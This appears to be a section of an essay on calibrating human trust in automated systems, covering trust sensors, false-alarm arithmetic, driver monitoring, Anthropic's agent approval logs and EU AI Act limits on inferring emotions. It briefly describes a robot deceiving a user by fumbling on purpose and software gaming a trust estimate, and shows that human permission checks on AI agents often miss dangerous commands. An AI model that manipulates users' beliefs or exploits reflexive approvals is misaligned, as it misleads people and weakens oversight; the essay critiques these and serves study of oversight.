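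The easiest way to raise trust often does not improve the system. The four-legged robot in the brick-counting experiment regained some trust by apologising, although its counting had not improved. A table-clearing robot that moves plastic bottles first gives the person evidence that it can grip and lift, but little evidence that it can handle glass. If the person's trust lacks functional specificity, a robot that grips too hard for glass could gain as much trust from moving the bottles as one that grips gently.

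The trust estimate from Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' filter rises when a driver looks longer at another task and scores more points on it. If a car's software adjusted its behaviour to maximise that estimate, it could raise it by offering a more absorbing game. The driver would then watch the road less, even though her opinion of the steering had not changed. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the estimate responds to things other than trust.

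The system should aim for correct reliance instead of higher trust. In the storm, a drone rewarded for trust would try to persuade people to leave every inspection to it, and they would be right half the time. They would be right about 86% of the time if they did every inspection themselves, which is what a drone rewarded for correct inspections would try to persuade them to do. Okamura and Yamada's rule aims for correct reliance, and so does Chen and colleagues' planner if the values it assigns to outcomes include a penalty for breaking a glass.

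This answers much of the objection, but the company that makes the system still estimates how reliable it is and how much harm its errors cause. A company that overestimates the reliability or underestimates the harm will unintentionally build a system that encourages people to rely on it too much. Someone outside the company would need to check both estimates against records of what happened in use.

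Even when the goal is correct reliance, some methods are unacceptable. A robot that deliberately fumbles a bottle so that someone will take the wine glass away from it gets the right result by making her falsely believe that it can't handle bottles. She may then move all the bottles herself next time, and if she discovers the trick, she will have reason to doubt everything else the robot does. Telling her that it often breaks glasses would achieve the same result and leave her able to judge when to trust it with other objects.

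Designers can test a proposed method by asking whether it would raise trust just as much in a worse system. A friendly voice or an apology probably would. An accurate record of how often the robot breaks glasses would not, because a worse robot would have a worse record.

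## Whether an estimate of trust can say when to rely on a system

Suppose software in a car estimates from a driver's gaze, hands and skin that she trusts the automated steering. For this to be a reason to let her rely on it, three things would have to be true:

1. The estimate is right, and she does trust the steering.
2. Her trust follows how well the car steers in these conditions.
3. With this much at stake, people should rely on a car that steers this well.

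Li and colleagues write that measuring trust in real time makes calibration easier. That may be true for someone who also knows how well the system is working, but a trust estimate doesn't provide that information.

| | The car steers well enough here | The car does not steer well enough here |
|---|---|---|
| **She trusts it** | She relies on it and is right to | Overtrust: she relies on it and may crash |
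| **She does not trust it** | Undertrust: she steers without needing to | She steers and is right to |

A perfect trust sensor would place every driver in the correct row of this table, but whether a driver should rely on the car depends on the column. Measurements of her gaze and skin provide evidence about the column only by reflecting her opinion of the car, which may be wrong.

### Better sensors or better-informed people

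Suppose a harbour manager wants to know whether the ship-identification program is working well at the moment, meaning better than the operator would. He has no window and sees only an estimate of whether the operator trusts the program. It works well by day and badly in fog, and the two conditions are equally common. How far the estimate should change his mind depends on how much more often she trusts the program when it is good:

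$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{trust})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{trust})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{trust}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{trust}\mid\text{bad})}$$

If she trusts the system 90% of the time by day and 80% of the time in fog, a reading that she trusts it moves the odds that it is working well from 1:1 to 9:8, a probability of 53%. The manager has learned almost nothing, even though the sensor made no mistake. The table repeats the calculation for a worse sensor and for an operator whose trust has more resolution.

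| How often the operator trusts the program | Sensor right 80% of the time | Sensor always right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% by day, 80% in fog | 52% | 53% |
| 90% by day, 20% in fog | 70% | 82% |

For the first operator, a perfect sensor adds one percentage point, while keeping the poor sensor and teaching her how fog affects the program adds about 18.

Real people's choices can be as uninformative as the first operator's. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, participants who got no warning left 85% of pictures to the drone before the storm and 78% during it, although the drone had become far less accurate. If storms were as common as clear weather, seeing one of these participants rely on the drone would raise the probability that it was working well from 50% to 52%. These figures measure choices rather than trust, but trust estimates often use choices as evidence.

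How people use a system can also depend on what they have heard about it. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, studied 96 people in a car with steering assistance set to either high or low capability. They varied the training separately, so that some drivers expected more than the car could do and others expected less. On public roads, drivers whose training had raised their expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, with either version of the steering assistance. A program that estimated trust from hand position would have detected which training the drivers had received, which did not indicate how well the car steered.

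To check whether a driver's trust follows the car's performance, researchers need a record of that performance. Anyone with this record can use it directly to decide when the driver should rely on the car. Her trust could add information only where there is no record, but then nobody can check that it still follows performance.

The way around this is to check people's trust in some conditions and assume that it stays accurate in others. If an operator's trust has risen and fallen with the program's accuracy in sun, rain and haze, her manager has some reason to listen when she doubts the program the first time it snows. But he is guessing that her judgement is still accurate in snow, and a better sensor would not make that guess more reliable.

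Even when an operator's trust in a program is accurate, how much risk is acceptable depends partly on how serious the program's mistakes are compared with the operator's own.

### When trust is evidence about a system

A person's trust in a system is better evidence of whether to rely on it when she has seen it succeed and fail many times and learned each result quickly. Suppose a plant operator uses two controllers, one that ruins one batch in 100 and another that ruins one in ten, and she sees each result within minutes. The chance that the worse controller ruins none of 100 batches is about 1 in 38,000. If she has run 100 batches with each controller and prefers one, a newcomer would do well to choose the same one.

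Experience with a system is much less useful if the user never learns whether it was right. A doctor might use a diagnostic program for ten years but send every patient on to another hospital and never learn what they turned out to have. She would feel like an expert on the program, but her trust might depend mostly on how often its answers agreed with her own. If she and the program tend to miss the same disease, their agreement in those cases will make her trust it more.

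The majority view of many users can also be reliable even when each user's own judgment is not. Suppose each user has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a program is good enough to rely on. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of 25 users will be right 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 users about 98% of the time.

Users' mistakes are rarely independent, because they read the same reviews and see the same advertising. If the errors in $n$ people's ratings have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the average rating is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

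$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between users is only 0.1, 100 users provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and 10,000 provide about as much as ten. A million satisfied customers may therefore be little better as evidence than a few people who tested the product separately.

Adding users makes the majority less likely to be right if each user is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 will be right about 16% of the time. Users can be wrong this often when errors are hard to see. A chatbot that translates a contract into a language its user can't read may produce smooth sentences even when it drops the word "not". Suppose two such chatbots write equally smoothly, but one makes five times as many mistakes. Users will have no reason to trust it less, so the last fraction in the manager's formula is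 1 and their trust leaves the odds unchanged. If the worse chatbot writes more smoothly, the fraction falls below 1, and high trust becomes evidence against the chatbot.

Failures that most users never see have a similar effect, since people who haven't seen a failure will probably trust a safer car and a more dangerous one about equally.

### How often a warning of overtrust would be right

A carmaker might use trust estimates for something more modest, such as warning a driver who trusts the car too much. The software would then need to know how well the car is doing as well as what the driver thinks of it. Suppose the carmaker has solved this and built a detector that sounds during 80% of the minutes in which a driver overtrusts the car (its *sensitivity*) and stays silent during 80% of the others (its *specificity*). If she overtrusts the car 5% of the time, the share of warnings that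 are right is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.80}{0.05\times0.80+0.95\times0.20}=\frac{0.04}{0.23}\approx17\%$$

Out of 1,000 minutes, the detector sounds in 40 of the 50 with overtrust and in 190 of the 950 without it. Even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones here, because minutes without overtrust are so much more common.

| Time with overtrust | Sensitivity | Specificity | Warnings that are right |
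|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 80% | 21% |
| 5% | 80% | 96% | 51% |
| 5% | 80% | 99% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Catching every case of overtrust would barely increase the share of warnings that are correct. For most warnings to be correct, the carmaker would have to cut the false alarm rate from 20% to about 4%. Published accuracy figures for trust recognition give little reason to expect that soon, and they often overstate accuracy for people the system has not seen before.

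The carmaker could wait for two warnings in a row before disturbing the driver. If false alarms occurred at random, this would raise the share of correct warnings to 46%. But a driver who sets off the detector because of her sunglasses or a stiff neck will probably set it off again a minute later.

If the detector classified the driver's trust once a minute, she would hear about 14 warnings an hour, 11 of them wrong. The detector is itself an automated system, so her trust in it should match its performance too. If she is well calibrated, she will doubt its warnings but trust it when it gives none, since it is then right almost 99% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming she never overtrusted the car would be right 95% of the time.

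It can be worth responding to a warning that is probably false. Only 40 warnings in 230 are correct, so responding is worthwhile if the benefit from a correct warning is more than 5.75 times the burden of each response. A glance at the road takes the driver almost no effort, so she should probably glance up every time. It would be different if the car switched off its steering whenever the detector sounded, because she would lose it needlessly 190 times for every 40 times that this helped. But she may not do this calculation, and after dozens of false alarms she may stop looking up, even for the 40 correct warnings.

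### Cameras that watch drivers

Many cars already have a camera pointed at the driver, but its software estimates attention, not trust. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires every car newly registered from July 2026 to have a system that warns distracted drivers. Under the technical rules, the system must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or faster. The regulation also limits what data the system may keep. In the United States, Congress directed the Department of Transportation in 2021 to research driver monitoring and then consider whether to require it.

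A system can warn a distracted driver without estimating her trust in the car, because a driver who has been looking at her lap for four seconds at 100 km/h is in danger however much she trusts it. She can also check the warning, because she knows whether she was looking at her lap. She would find it much harder to check a message saying that she trusted the car too much.

Drivers' behaviour can also change while their reported trust stays about the same. Midway through the test-track part of Russell and colleagues' experiment, each driver was surprised, either by the car leaving its lane or by a slow vehicle suddenly coming into view ahead. Afterwards, drivers were more likely to have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but their trust ratings, which were high and had been rising, did not change significantly. A camera would have recorded this extra care, which did not show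 up in the ratings. The ratings may have been too coarse to register a small loss of trust, or the drivers may have still trusted the car but decided to watch it more closely.

More attention doesn't guarantee a better response. Neither the training nor the steering's capability measurably affected how fast drivers responded to the surprise, and several left the car to brake for the slow vehicle by itself. On the Volvo test track, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 28% still crashed into an obstacle they were looking at.

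Those crashes are the best argument for measuring trust as well as attention, because the drivers who crashed had all reported high trust. But they reported it afterwards, and nobody has shown that a sensor could have identified them beforehand. For now, telling drivers exactly which obstacles the car won't avoid would be more useful, although some of the Volvo drivers had been told this and still crashed.

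### What an AI agent's approval log shows

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as editing files or running commands, instead of only answering questions. One example is Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic sells to programmers. Its users can approve each action or let it act without asking, and can interrupt it at any time. Logs of these choices record far more instances of reliance than a laboratory study could.

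In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests that trust builds with experience. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Measuring trust by automatic approval would therefore suggest that experienced users trust Claude more than beginners do, while measuring it by interruptions would suggest the opposite.

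Anthropic's plausible explanation is that people change how they supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. Users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% they already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. These percentages are approximate because Claude sorted the interruptions into categories.

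The rise in automatic approval is just as ambiguous. A programmer may approve everything because she has found over hundreds of sessions that Claude rarely makes a serious mistake on her kind of work. She may also do it because she has missed Claude's mistakes and overestimates it, or because she has a deadline and no time to review each change. The log shows the same setting in all three cases, but only the first is justified trust. Part of the rise may also occur without anyone changing their behaviour, because people who dislike Claude Code probably stop using it long before their 750th session.

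Haste and the effort of checking could explain another of Anthropic's findings. Among customers who build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. This difference is unlikely to mean that they trust agents most with the hardest work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may be responsible for more of the complex tasks.

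To separate justified trust from overtrust, researchers need to know how well the agent performed. Anthropic found that from August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on its staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff seem to have been right to intervene less, but these averages can't show whether they intervened at the right moments.

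Permission settings can make trust look broader than it is. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of active command-line users had rules that let Claude run anything through a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action. A user who wrote such a rule to let Claude run her tests may have trusted it only with tests, but the log would record that she had allowed almost any action.

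Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many approve them by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which may mean that they read plans more carefully, or that plans contain more to disagree with.

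A planted error is better evidence because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop would be expected if a long run of harmless requests teaches people to stop reading them, and a driver who hears 14 mostly false warnings an hour might similarly stop paying attention. However, unless Anthropic timed the swap at random, testers who reached 50 requests before it may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

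The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose. In Lee and See's terms they were not vulnerable, and their approvals may show inattention more than trust. They might have read more carefully if the command had threatened their own files. Anthropic used the study to support replacing most permission requests in its product with an automated check, so an independent replication would be useful. Even so, 910 approvals of a dangerous command are a strong reason not to treat an approval as a considered judgement that an action is safe.

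### Legal limits on inferring trust

An employer in the EU who uses AI to estimate workers' trust from their non-verbal behaviour might be breaking the law. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not mention trust, so it is unclear whether trust counts as an emotion under the ban.

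The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* contain the fullest official interpretation of the ban. The Commission applies the ban only to inferences from biometric data, but defines such data broadly. It includes facial expressions, posture, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeat and EEG, which are most of the signals that trust researchers use.

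The Commission also wants "emotion" read broadly, and writes that nobody should get round the ban "by referring to attitudes". This doesn't settle whether the ban covers trust, which Lee and See define as an attitude, because the Commission's example is an *angry* attitude, which is an emotion. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems give the same example. An operator's belief that a pump controller will work need not involve any feeling.

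The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. Trust is closer to an intention if it is a willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues hold. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering intentions too, but the Forum thinks the text leaves this unclear.

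The Commission's examples suggest that whether the ban applies depends largely on how a system reaches its estimate. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are consulting forbidden material, but the ban applies if the software also detects anxiety. It also covers software that uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. By analogy, an employer could probably record how often an operator looks at a display. But a program that infers fear from her skin, then distrust from her fear, has inferred an emotion, whatever its maker calls the result. Software that calculates a trust score directly from glances falls between these cases, and no court decision or official example settles whether the ban covers it.

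Even the definition of biometric data is open to dispute. Under the EU's general data protection law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's identification. The Commission does not apply this condition to the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the AI Act itself calls for interpreting its definition in light of the data protection law. If the condition did apply, the ban would not cover many systems that read emotions from people they can't identify.

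The European Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, as covering threats to life and health but not to property. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals if a lapse would put someone in danger, but may not use the data to judge their performance. Trust monitoring might therefore qualify in a chemical plant, but not in a dairy that wanted to use it to save milk.

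The employer must also ask whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. This is a hard test for trust monitoring to pass, because Okamura and Yamada's warnings, which used people's choices and the drone's accuracy rather than body sensors, got people to inspect more pictures themselves. An employer would have to show that measuring workers' trust prevents accidents that such warnings would not.

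Fatigue falls outside the ban because the Act treats it as a physical state. An employer can therefore use a camera to warn a lorry driver that she is falling asleep, but may not be allowed to use the same pictures to estimate whether she trusts the lorry. The Commission counts vehicles as workplaces, but the ban does not cover her own car, where a system that reads her emotions is instead classed as "high-risk", which brings further duties for its maker. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft guidelines also put smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate in this class. These duties have not started yet. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives the expected dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

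The ban applies even if workers agree to the monitoring, since its only exceptions are for medicine and safety. A worker who depends on her employer for wages may not feel free to refuse a wristband, which is the reason for the ban and also why her agreement would count for little. If an exception does apply, the Commission expects employers to follow data protection law, including its rules on consent, and to consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it. These laws applied before the AI Act. In 2022, for example, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

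A log of a programmer's approvals is not biometric data, so a company could probably use it to estimate her trust in an AI agent without breaching the ban, although data protection law would still apply. If the company also analysed the rhythm of her typing, it would be using biometric data. The law therefore gives employers a reason to prefer behavioural records, which are less physically intrusive but are affected just as much by workload and haste.

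### What a decision to rely needs

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know how often it goes wrong in the present conditions, how serious its errors are, and how much work it takes to check for them, none of which an estimate of trust measures.

Suppose a programmer can spend ten seconds reading each of her agent's actions before allowing it. If one file edit in 100 is wrong and takes five minutes to undo, skipping the check adds an average of three seconds of repair work per edit, so checking every edit would waste her time. If one database deletion in 1,000 is wrong and takes 200 hours to repair, skipping the check adds an average of 12 minutes per deletion. A ten-second check is then well worth it, even though the agent gets deletions wrong only a tenth as often as edits.

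The value of the check also depends on how good she is at it. If she catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, her ten-second check saves an average of 98 seconds. The check is still worthwhile, but it leaves an expected loss of more than ten minutes per deletion. A backup that she could restore in five minutes would reduce the loss far more than reading more carefully would. In its autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, so it would be practical for a company to protect those with much more than a permission request.

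An error rate must also apply to the conditions at hand. An average over all weathers would have misled the harbour operator, as would an average over all commands for the programmer. When there are few records, the system's own estimate of its uncertainty can help. Suppose a program is wrong in 5% of cases and marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful. If 21% of the doubtful answers and 1% of the others are wrong, a person who checks only the doubtful fifth will see 84% of the errors.

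This works only if the program's uncertainty matches its chance of being wrong. Claude Code stops to ask its user a question at least twice as often during the hardest tasks as during the easiest, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the program has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Comparing its questions with its mistakes, including those it made without asking, would show whether it is.

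After someone has established that people rely on a system when they shouldn't, a trust estimate can still help explain why. Suppose records show that several harbour operators let the program identify too many ships in fog. Some may think it works well in fog and need to see its results. Others may know that it doesn't but have too many ships to identify, so they need more time or another colleague. Their manager could use eye trackers and skin sensors to tell the two groups apart, but asking the operators first would be cheaper.
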